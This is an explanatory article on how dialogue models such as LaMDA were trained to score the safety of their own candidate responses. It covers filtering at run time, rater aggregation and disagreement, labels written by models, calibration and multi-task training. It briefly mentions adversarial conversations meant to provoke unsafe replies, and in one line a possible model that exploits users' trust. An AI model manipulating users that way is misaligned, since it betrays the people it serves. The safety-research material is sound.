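# Training dialogue models to rate the safety of their own responses, and filtering responses at run time

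## What the method does and where it came from

A dialogue model is a language model trained to produce the next turn of a conversation. Developers can also train the same model to predict whether human raters would call a response safe. At run time, the system writes several possible responses, scores each one for safety, discards those that score too low and sends the best of the rest. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, a family of Google dialogue models named LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications.

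### One turn through the system

Thoppilan and colleagues asked two versions of their model which essential oils to use for a kidney infection. The version with no safety training answered "Uranium." The finished version told the user to go to a doctor and added that essential oils can soothe an infection but will not cure it.

To illustrate the filter, suppose one model had written both responses to the same question, plus a third, vaguer one. The third response and all the numbers below are invented.

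| Candidate | Safety score | Quality score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Uranium." | 0.04 | not needed | discarded |
| See a doctor; oils may soothe but will not cure | 0.97 | 0.90 | sent |
| "I don't know much about oils." | 0.95 | 0.35 | kept, but outranked |

The context is the conversation so far, which here is just the user's question. The candidates are the three responses, and the generator is the part of the system that writes them. Each candidate gets a safety score, which is the model's predicted probability that raters would call it safe. With a threshold of 0.80, the system removes "Uranium." It then ranks the other two by quality (in LaMDA, by how sensible, specific and interesting raters would probably find them) and shows the user only the highest-ranked one.

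Discarding "Uranium." doesn't change the generator, which is just as likely to write it the next time someone asks. The filter can only choose among the candidates it gets, so it can't supply a good response when all of them are bad.

### How a language model writes, and why its candidates differ

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens for LaMDA) comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the response is complete.

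The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of existing text and changes the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. LaMDA's pre-training text contained 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web documents, and the largest model took almost 58 days to pre-train on 1,024 specialised chips. Pre-training produces a program that continues text but does not yet follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, calls this a "base model", which is the usual term.

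Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose to produce the behaviour they want. It can take very little data. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that all their human-annotated examples amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

The candidates differ from one another because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the picks are. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, the token's probability is

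$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67% chance of being drawn at a temperature (T) of 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. Developers can also use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens and so excludes very unlikely words. For the version of LaMDA without fine-tuning, Thoppilan and colleagues drew 16 candidate responses per context, with k set to 40.

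An older technique, beam search, involves no chance. It builds several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at every step. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared it with sampling by asking Google's chatbot Meena why it liked the ocean. The ten best responses from beam search were all variations on two sentences, one of them a claim to love the ocean rather than like it. Sampling gave ten different responses, including one about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology. A safety filter needs that kind of variety, because near-copies of one sentence will mostly pass or fail together.

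The scoring half of the system is a classifier, a model that takes an input and outputs a category or a probability for each category, as an email spam filter does. A safety classifier learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, then estimates the label for new responses. It should take in the context as well as the response, since "yes, go ahead" can be harmless or appalling depending on the question. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that many detectors worked on only one conversational turn at a time.

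### Where the abuse and bad advice come from

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whatever the text says. Public conversation contains insults, slurs, jokes mocking people in trouble and confident false claims about medicine, so a model that predicts it well will also produce some of these. Thoppilan and colleagues give this as the reason they did not expect pre-training alone to make a model safe.

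Facebook researchers had already measured this imitation. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) gave Reddit conversations to a small model pre-trained on Reddit, then ran both its responses and the responses people had written through a safety classifier. The classifier flagged 18.5% of the human responses and 17.8% of the model's.

They repeated the test on much politer conversations, in which paid workers were getting to know each other. The classifier flagged only 3.8% of the human responses but 12.1% of the model's, so some of what the model had learned from Reddit carried over. Fine-tuning on polite conversations like these lowered the model's figures to 9.5% in the Reddit contexts and 1.6% in the polite ones. These percentages come from a classifier, not human raters. Roller and colleagues warn that such classifiers make mistakes, but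 the pattern is still clear enough.

A list of banned words would miss most of these responses. When Roller and colleagues checked the Reddit-trained model's responses in Reddit contexts against such a list, 4.4% contained a listed word, so at least three quarters of the responses the classifier flagged contained none. Bad advice, such as the response "Uranium.", may contain no offensive words at all.

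Another remedy is to clean the training text. Meena's developers removed every message that a commercial text classifier marked as potentially unsafe or offensive, but they still ran a safety classifier on the finished model's responses. Roller and colleagues explain that cleaning is not enough because dialogue models tend to copy from their context, so a user who opens with abuse can get an abusive reply. Xu and colleagues add that a model trained without any offensive language may respond badly when a user brings it up.

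### From Meena to LaMDA

Meena, which Google presented in January 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. It already used the sampling half of the later method. For each context, it generated 20 candidate responses and chose the one to which it gave the highest probability, a procedure that Adiwardana and colleagues call sample-and-rank. Their main measure was the average of the percentage of responses that raters found sensible and the percentage they found specific. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 20 raised this average by about ten points, but increasing it further to 400 made the responses less sensible.

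Meena's developers also discarded some candidate responses outright. A rule that removed any candidate repeating an earlier turn raised the score from 74% to 79%. A separate classifier removed candidates that looked sensitive or toxic. Adiwardana and colleagues describe this safety layer in only one sentence, so Meena is a precedent for the design but not evidence that it works.

BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot of April 2020, resembled LaMDA less than Meena did. Roller and colleagues compared beam search with sample-and-rank, found no significant difference in how engaging the conversations were, and chose beam search. They also offered an optional safety classifier. In their own tests with human partners, they applied it to the humans' messages but not the model's, and dropped conversations in which the person's messages were flagged.

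Later in 2020 Xu and colleagues described adding a separate classifier as the classic way to make a chatbot safe, and called a generator followed by such a classifier a "two-stage" model. Their version replaced a flagged response with a stock apology or a change of subject. They objected that two models cost more to run than one, and that anyone who downloads an open model can easily remove the second stage. They argued that, in the long run, safety should be part of the dialogue model itself.

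LaMDA kept Meena's basic steps of sampling, discarding and ranking responses, and several of Meena's developers worked on it. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The two important changes were that LaMDA ranked candidates by predicted human ratings of quality instead of raw probability, and that it used multi-task training so that the same model could both generate and classify responses. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a Google blog post about the project, describe how the system generates several candidates, predicts their ratings, filters out those with low safety scores, re-ranks the others and sends the top one. They also call the work on measuring safety "very early".

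### What came after

LaMDA took a long time to reach the public. Google's executives had refused to release Meena, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, but management turned down requests to build it into Google Assistant or to open a public demonstration. In June 2022 the model became famous when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. From that August, some users in the United States could sign up to try LaMDA in a small experimental app. Google did not announce Bard, a general chatbot that ran on LaMDA, until February 2023, after the unexpected success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's PaLM models and then its Gemini models succeeded LaMDA, and Bard is now called Gemini.

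By then most developers had settled on a different way of using human judgements, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two responses to the same context. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then train the generator to write responses that the preference model scores highly. RLHF therefore changes the generator itself, whereas LaMDA's filter only selects from the generator's output. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. Practice has also changed since 2022. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a shift towards methods that train directly on people's preferences, without sampling new responses during training, and a growing use of AI systems instead of people as judges.

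Developers still use safety classifiers, but most are again separate from the model that generates the responses. The usual form today is the guard model, a language model fine-tuned to rate users' messages, a dialogue model's responses, or both. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls guardrails of this kind the dominant approach to safety classification and traces them to Llama Guard, which Meta built on its Llama language models in 2023. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guard models as a common safety layer. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, whereas LaMDA's safety training used about 48,000 conversational turns.

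Current practice looks more like Meena's arrangement than LaMDA's, although guard models keep one of LaMDA's ideas, that a language model can learn to rate responses as well as write them. The popularity of guard models is weak evidence that sharing parameters was a mistake, because a separate guard works with any generator, including another company's, and that alone could explain why so many exist.

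Many products now combine training with filtering. Slack describes its guardrails as a layer on top of the safety measures built into the language models it uses. Administrators can tighten its content filters or turn them off without losing the other protections.

This history leaves three questions open. Does filtering make harmful responses rarer, and how many harmless ones does it also remove? Does sharing parameters between the generator and the classifier help? Is either the filter or the sharing still worth having once developers have trained the generator itself to be safe?

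## Writing safety objectives and collecting human ratings

People need a definition of "unsafe" before they can rate responses for safety. LaMDA's developers wrote the definition first, then collected conversations that would test it, then hired people to rate the model's responses. Any mistakes in these ratings carry over into the filter.

### The objectives

Thoppilan and colleagues started from Google's published AI principles and wrote a list of rules that responses should never break. They grouped these safety objectives into three families:

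1. Avoid creating risks of harm. The ten entries here run from instructions for violent crime to gratuitous profanity. They also cover sexual content, the promotion of alcohol or gambling, and advice about health or money.
2. Avoid unjust impacts on people, especially those related to characteristics such as race, religion, disability or age. This covers slurs, comparisons of people to animals or diseases, and claims that one group is inferior to another.
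3. Avoid harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. This covers conspiracy theories, claims that contradict expert consensus, and taking a position for or against a political party.

Some of these rules are very broad. The rule on health advice, read literally, forbids even the good response in the kidney infection example, which told the user that essential oils can soothe an infection. Two sensible raters could easily disagree about whether it breaks the rule. Thoppilan and colleagues called their list illustrative and wrote it for American society. They left some risks for later work, such as a model that exploits users' trust.

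Dialogue models built for other uses need other safety objectives. *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets objectives for a Chinese counselling service, and counts a response as unsafe if it does the person seeking help little or no good. Three annotators with counselling experience labelled responses in 7,935 conversations. They labelled only 19 responses as "toxic language" but 3,543 as "linguistic neglect", which means dodging the person's problem or changing the subject. A filter trained on LaMDA's objectives would probably pass most of those 3,543. Facebook's two-stage chatbot sometimes changed the subject on purpose as a safe fallback, which the counselling objectives would count as unsafe.

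### Collecting the conversations

Thoppilan and colleagues collected about 8,000 conversations with 48,000 turns. The people talking to LaMDA were a mix of Google employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, who knew that the model had no safety filter switched on. They had three kinds of conversation with it:

- In natural conversations, they could talk about anything.
- In sensitive conversations, they opened with a topic that they themselves considered controversial or uncomfortable.
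- In adversarial conversations, they tried at every turn to provoke an unsafe response, and pressed a thumbs-down button when they got one.

Each conversation lasted five to ten exchanges. In the adversarial ones, people stopped after five if the model had already given an unsafe response, and otherwise kept trying to get one for up to ten.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most participants found the common failures but missed the rare ones. The conversations therefore contain few examples of rare failures for training a classifier, although some rare failures could do more damage than the common ones. The participants were also fairly similar in age and education. Among those who filled in a survey, 56% were aged 25 to 34, nobody was 65 or over, and 91% had a degree.

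### From three votes to one label

A different group of people rated the responses. Before they started, ten testers tried versions of the task on 25 conversations each, and four specialists judged 100 conversations as a reference for checking the raters' work. Three crowdworkers then read each response in context and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether it broke each objective.

To combine the answers, Thoppilan and colleagues took the objectives one at a time. A response scored 1, meaning safe, if at least two of the three raters answered "no" for every objective. Otherwise it scored 0. This can produce odd results, as in this invented example:

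| | Objective 1: harm | Objective 2: unjust impact | Objective 3: misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | yes | no | no |
| Rater B | no | yes | no |
| Rater C | no | no | no |
| "No" votes | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every objective gets at least two "no" votes, so the response enters the training data as safe, although two of the three raters objected to it. If A and B had objected under the same objective, it would have counted as unsafe. Raters could split this way over a joke about a massacre of an ethnic minority. One might see an insult to victims of violence, which comes under harm, and another might see hatred of a group, which comes under unjust impact.

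Under this rule, only a "no" vote counts towards labelling a response safe, so two "maybe" votes on the same objective are enough to label it unsafe.

The crowdworkers rated 48,348 responses, of which 41,810 (86%) counted as safe. The unsafe labels were 5,570 for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation. These total 9,390 labels for only 6,538 unsafe responses, so many responses broke more than one objective.

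### What a majority can and cannot correct

Several raters are better than one because a majority can outvote a careless mistake. Suppose each rater answers a single yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Five raters, the number used for LaMDA's quality ratings, would cut it to 5.8%.

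A safety label depends on three questions, though, and a safe response counts as unsafe if the majority is wrong on any one of them. At the same error rate, a safe response would be labeled unsafe 28% of the time (1 − 0.896³). The real raters must have made fewer of these mistakes, since only 14% of all responses were labeled unsafe.

The bigger problem is the assumption that raters err independently, since voting can correct scattered mistakes but not one that most raters share. Suppose raters err 10% of the time on four fifths of the responses and 60% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because those responses are in a dialect that few of them speak. The average error rate is still 20%, but the majority of three is now wrong on 15.2% of responses, because it is wrong on 64.8% of the difficult fifth. With five raters, the error rate on that fifth rises to 68.3%.

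LaMDA had 116 raters, all in the United States. Of these, 34% were aged 25 to 34 and 4% were 65 or over. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that the younger group was over-represented and that the pool might not reflect the model's users. They also admitted that they had not examined patterns of disagreement between raters and had made only limited efforts to compare the ratings with experts' judgements. Crowdworkers later judged the finished model's responses by the same rule, so problems that both they and the original raters overlooked would not show up in LaMDA's test results.

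### How much people disagree

In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook had tried to record disagreement about safety in a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. They asked crowdworkers to chat with several dialogue models and try to elicit unsafe responses. The crowdworkers marked each response safe or unsafe and, for unsafe ones, guessed what share of the population would object: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

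The collection contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The models wrote roughly half of all the messages and about a third of the offensive ones, so about a quarter of their responses were offensive. The crowdworkers wrote the rest of the offensive messages, because insulting a chatbot or asking it inappropriate questions was a good way to get an offensive reply. Most of these were hate speech, personal attacks or subtler remarks without profanity.

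The labels cover both sides of the conversation, so developers can train a classifier to check users' messages as well as the model's. But the labels are about offensiveness, so politely worded bad advice might well count as safe.

Xu and colleagues were still asking one person to guess what other people would think. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many people's own ratings of each conversation. Several of these researchers had worked on LaMDA, and they took their conversations from the collection its developers used. For the part of the dataset called DICES-350, they had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In another part, raters in the United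 States and India gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations.

Raters answered 16 questions about the last response in each of the 350 conversations. The questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict was "unsafe". In the earlier example, raters A and B would therefore both count as objecting, and the majority verdict would be "unsafe".

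Just over 60% of the individual verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. Aroyo and colleagues also had one of Google's trust and safety experts label each conversation and five others check the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%.

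The crowd was therefore much more lenient than the experts, even though one "yes" settled a rater's verdict. Leaving aside the unsure answers, the crowd could only have looked more lenient if the same votes had been counted separately for each objective, as LaMDA's developers did. This doesn't prove the crowd wrong, because although the experts know the raters' guidelines well and help to write them, the crowd is more like the people who use a chatbot. The 34% also overstates the problem for ordinary chat, because Aroyo and colleagues chose a sample in which half the conversations already had an unsafe label.

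Collecting over a hundred ratings per conversation makes it easier to see disagreement that three raters can miss. If 40% of the pool would call a response unsafe, three raters picked at random will produce an unsafe majority about 35% of the time. The label then depends on which raters were picked, and a classifier trained on it learns nothing about the disagreement. Careless raters add to the noise. If the 19 poor raters had stayed in the pool of 123, a random group of three would have included at least one of them about 40% of the time.

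Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the raters' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a statistical model that separates the effects of a rater's background from the habits of individual raters and from differences between conversations. Ethnicity and gender each made little difference alone, but combinations of the two mattered. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same ethnicity, while Asian women as a whole reported fewer than Asian men. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe. Older raters also gave fewer unsafe ratings, so LaMDA's fairly young raters may have been stricter than an older pool.

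These results mean that a representative pool is harder to recruit, because having the right number of women and the right number of Asian raters does not guarantee the right number of Asian women. Obtaining such results also requires large samples. The 104 raters in DICES-350 included only 13 multiracial people across all ages and genders.

Disagreement of this kind is normal in safety work. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

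$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each call 86% of responses safe, as in LaMDA's data, they would agree by chance 76% of the time, so actual agreement on 90% of responses gives a kappa of only 0.58. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, where people tried to provoke harmful responses, raters reached only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. The three annotators in Qiu and colleagues' mental health study reached 0.52, even though they reviewed their labels whenever agreement on a batch fell below 0.4.

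### Predicting each rater instead of the majority

If raters have their own reasons for disagreeing, developers can train a classifier to predict each person's rating. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did this for hate speech and emotion in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a few months before the LaMDA paper appeared. Díaz and Prabhakaran also worked on LaMDA.

Their model is another use of multi-task training, in which each task is to predict one annotator. A shared network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training minimises the total error over the labels that people actually gave:

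$$L = \sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} \ell\big(f_a(h(x_i)),\, y_{ia}\big)$$

In this formula, h is the shared network, x_i is a text, f_a is the output layer for annotator a, y_ia is that annotator's label for the text, and A_i is the set of annotators who labelled it. The function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The developers can take a majority vote of the predictions to get a single answer.

On hate speech, this model reached an F1 score of 59.49, against 57.32 for a model trained on majority labels. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are really hateful with the share of hateful texts that the model flags.) The results for emotions were mixed. Training took little extra time. The spread of the model's predictions also tracked actual disagreement among annotators better than more conventional estimates of uncertainty did.

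For a safety filter, the spread of ratings may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy. A classifier of this kind could estimate that 35% of raters would object to a response, and the developers could decide whether 35% is too many. They could also give more weight to groups that are under-represented in the rater pool. Majority labels don't record how many raters disagreed, so a classifier trained on them learns to predict only the majority's judgment.

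Giving each annotator a separate output layer becomes awkward when there are thousands of annotators or when some have labelled very little. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators instead. They calculated the agreement between every pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, used an algorithm to group people who tended to agree, and took a majority vote within each group. Then they trained a model to predict each group's label.

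They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion. On hate speech, predicting the groups with a shared network gave an average F1 score of 73.9, against 61.2 for training on the overall majority vote. In Zulu, the majority-vote model scored 21.0 and the group model 89.7, which suggests that the majority-vote model failed to train. Without Zulu, the average gain is still about eight points.

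Belay and colleagues scored every model on how well it reproduced the overall majority label. Their results show that information about disagreement helps to predict the majority label, but they show little about whether minority views had more influence. Both studies also concern hate speech, sentiment and emotion rather than the safety of a chatbot's responses. LaMDA's developers had enough data to try the method. They collected three ratings for each of 48,348 responses, which is about 145,000 ratings in total and an average of 1,250 per rater.

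### Labels written by other models

Developers now often use language models to write safety labels and ask people to check only a sample. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on models. They had GPT-5 extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then built 51,000 examples covering 13 language settings. Five models from different companies judged whether each example broke its paired rule, and the researchers kept only the examples on which at least four models agreed.

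Ten people rated each of 80 examples per language, about 2% of the collection, and their judgements matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average. Getting three human ratings for every example would have required over 150,000 ratings from people fluent in each language. When the rules change, developers can also rerun the labelling models with the new wording instead of recruiting new raters.

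How closely models match people depends heavily on the material. *MME-Safety* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 35 human annotators. GPT-4o matched the majority of annotators on 94% of the severity labels for the study's dataset, with a kappa of 0.90, and the kappa for response labels was 0.79. The comparison is small because each annotator labelled only 20 samples, but the agreement is much higher than that between human raters in many safety studies.

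Agreement was lower in *IndicSafe* (2026), which found a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators on responses in South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the differences to borderline cases because giving partial credit for near misses raised the kappa, but an increase to only 0.67 is weak support for that explanation.

Self-harm seems especially difficult to judge. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), several model judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, but all of them scored below 60% on self-harm. On material about child sexual abuse, the best judge reached 78%. An average over all topics can therefore hide a serious weakness in one of them.

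A model's rating mistakes can also lean in one direction. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of native speakers of six languages on the same kinds of responses. The native speakers rated 56.7% of the base model's responses as harmful, while GPT-4 rated only 30.8% as harmful. GPT-4 was also more lenient on all three fine-tuned versions. GPT-4 is an old model now, and the 2026 results suggest that newer models do better. But a classifier trained on labels like GPT-4's would learn to pass many responses that people consider harmful, and a test that used the same judge would not reveal the problem.

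Shared bias is a bigger problem when one model labels 48,000 responses, because any systematic mistake it makes will affect every response of the same kind. Using models from five companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Human checking is not always independent either. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one trained annotator and six open models sorted 2,123 conversations with AI companions into nine categories, with a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the human labels while looking at the models' answers, and the revised labels became the standard for testing how well models judge such conversations. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it also pulls the standard towards the models' answers.

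Model labellers are probably good enough for clear violations of a specific rule, where people mostly agree too. Human ratings add most on disputed cases. Zhao and colleagues kept only the examples on which four of five models agreed, which removed many of the cases where knowing how people were divided would have been most useful. The 81.6% agreement with human raters also excludes those cases.

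## Training one model to write responses and predict ratings

LaMDA's developers had about 48,000 rated responses and a pre-trained model that could only continue text. They wrote each rating as text so that the model could learn to predict it as a continuation.

### Both tasks as text

Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the two formats with one short exchange. A writing example consists of a context and a response, separated by the word RESPONSE, as in "What's up? RESPONSE not much." A rating example adds the name of an attribute and a rating, as in "What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0". One response can appear in several rating examples, and this one also appears with "SENSIBLE 1" and "INTERESTING 0". An UNSAFE rating of 0 means the response is safe, whereas the raters' combined label used 1 for safe.

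During training, the model processes the whole sequence, but the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is calculated only on the response in a writing example and only on the final 0 or 1 in a rating example.

This restriction matters because the rated data contain over 6,500 unsafe responses. If the loss also covered the responses in rating examples, training the model to rate "Uranium." as unsafe would also train it to write that response.

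### The two losses and their weight

Let c be the context, r the response with tokens r_1 to r_n, a the attribute name and y the rating. The model, with parameters θ, gives each possible next token a probability p_θ. The losses for one writing example and one rating example are

$$L_{\text{write}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

$$L_{\text{rate}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, r, a)$$

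Both losses are large when the model gives a low probability to the correct token. If the correct rating is 0 and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the rating loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

Multi-task training usually minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = L_{\text{write}} + \lambda L_{\text{rate}}$$

Thoppilan and colleagues describe a mix of writing and rating tasks but don't give a weight or the proportions. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) use an explicit weight. They train one model to solve maths problems and to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct.

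The influence of ratings on training depends on λ, the weight on each rating example, and on the mix of examples in each batch (the group of examples used for one parameter update). Suppose a batch has 24 writing examples with 20-token responses and 8 rating examples, so that 480 response tokens and 8 rating tokens contribute to the loss. If every token counts equally, ratings supply less than 2% of the terms. λ would have to be 60 to give the two tasks equal weight.

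Developers could instead put more rating examples in each batch, which on average has much the same effect as raising λ. However, a high λ makes each update depend heavily on a few ratings, some of them wrong. Putting more rating examples in each batch means training on a small collection many times, which makes it easier for the model to memorise the labels.

### Reading off the safety score

At run time, the software adds the word UNSAFE to the end of a finished candidate response and uses the model's probability that the next token is 0 as the safety score. The model has already processed the context and the response and doesn't have to write anything, so computing the score only requires processing a few more tokens.

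The model also gives some probability to tokens other than 0 and 1. Developers of guard models commonly ignore those tokens and rescale the two that matter, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. If z_0 and z_1 are the model's raw scores for the two rating tokens, the safety score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

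Raw scores of 3 and 1, for example, give a safety score of 0.88.

### Why a threshold needs calibration

A safety classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often raters call responses safe. For example, raters should label as safe about 88% of the responses that score 0.88. Each LaMDA label combines a panel's ratings, so the 88% refers to these combined labels, not to the share of individual raters who would approve of each response.

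In this invented example, a classifier gives only four different scores to 1,000 candidates. The next paragraphs explain the correction in the last column.

| Safety score | Candidates | Labelled safe by raters | Share safe | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 600 | 525 | 87.5% | 0.875 |
| 0.86 | 200 | 142 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.25 |

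A threshold of 0.80 keeps the 800 candidates in the first two rows. If their scores were accurate, 40 of these responses (5%) would be unsafe, but the raters found 133 (16.6%).

The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error. For each group of similar scores, it takes the gap between the average score and the actual share, then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of each group:

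$$\text{ECE} = 0.6(0.105) + 0.2(0.15) + 0.1(0.10) + 0.1(0.15) = 0.118$$

This classifier is overconfident, meaning its scores are too close to 0 and 1. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, just as the sampling temperature does. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of rated responses they kept out of training. Here T = 2 works almost perfectly. For example, a score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Halving the raw scores takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or a score of 0.875.

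The correction changes what the threshold means but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. After correction, a threshold of 0.80 keeps only the first row. To keep the original 800 candidates, a developer has to set the threshold at 0.70, which makes the risk more obvious.

Developers can choose a threshold without calibrating the scores by having people rate a sample of candidates and finding the cut-off that lets through an acceptable share of unsafe ones. But they would have to repeat this whenever they wanted a different level of risk, and they could infer very little from an uncalibrated score of 0.80 alone. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a threshold for LaMDA without giving its value or describing any calibration.

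Overconfidence is common. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found average calibration errors between 11.4% and 28.0% when the models judged responses. Several guards gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag about 1,400 items as unsafe, and all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with the best temperatures ranging from 2.7 to 9.0.

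A well-calibrated classifier can still perform poorly, though. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation for why pre-trained language models tend to be well calibrated while many classifiers are not. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. People who train classifiers watch the error rate, and often continue after the loss starts to rise, when the classifier is mostly becoming more confident. For a model like LaMDA, this suggests watching the rating loss on unseen responses and stopping when it rises, even if accuracy is still improving slightly.

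### A rating token or a separate output layer

Writing the rating as a token isn't the only way to get a score. Developers can add a classification head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into class probabilities. *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$P(\cdot \mid x) = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{h}W)$$

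Here x is the text, **h** is the list of numbers the model computes at the last token, and W is a new table of weights. The softmax function turns the product of W and **h** into probabilities that add up to 1. In LaMDA, **h** has 8,192 numbers, so a head with two classes would need only 16,384 new weights on top of the model's 137 billion. Training can still combine the head's loss with the language-model loss in a weighted sum.

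A classification head outputs only class probabilities, so it assigns no probability to irrelevant tokens and its labels can't appear in a response. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found a calibration error of 0.094 for a head with five classes and recommends heads for systems that act on confidence scores. It also reports an error of 0.017 on a task with 14 labels, but most labels don't apply to a given document, which makes a low error easy to achieve. For confidence scores, a head has less of an advantage over LaMDA's format than over a model that writes its verdict in words, because LaMDA's single 0 or 1 also comes with a probability.

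Heads also make it easy to score a response before it is finished. The streaming version of Alibaba's guard model, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has one head that rates the user's message and another that rates each token of the response as it appears. DIRECTOR, a dialogue model from 2022, uses a head to help choose the next token.

The rating token uses output weights that pre-training has already adjusted, while a new head starts from scratch. Developers can also add another attribute by writing examples that name it, without changing the model's structure. Sareen and colleagues compared the two designs and found that a model with a rating token was better than versions with a separate head at both solving maths problems and judging solutions. This is decent evidence for the token, but it comes from small models and from maths, where every label is right. The gap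 may be different for safety ratings.

### The order in which LaMDA was trained

LaMDA's fine-tuning for safety and quality had three steps:

1. The developers trained the pre-trained model to predict the ratings.
2. They used the resulting classifier to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, and kept 800,000 that it rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. They trained the model to write the responses in those 800,000 turns.

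The classifier has to come first because it chooses the text for the third step. It removes 68% of the turns, but most of these were probably dull or vague rather than dangerous, since raters had called 86% of LaMDA's own responses safe even though people deliberately provoked it in some of the conversations. Cheng and Thoppilan say the aim was to increase the proportion of high-quality candidate responses. The filter then has more good responses to choose from.

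The ratings therefore affect the generator in two ways. First, learning to predict ratings changes the weights that the model also uses to write responses. Any benefit from this is indirect, because the rating loss doesn't reward the model for writing safe responses. Second, the cleaned data gives the generator 800,000 approved responses to imitate. A separate classifier would work just as well for cleaning the data, because this only requires a list of turns to keep.

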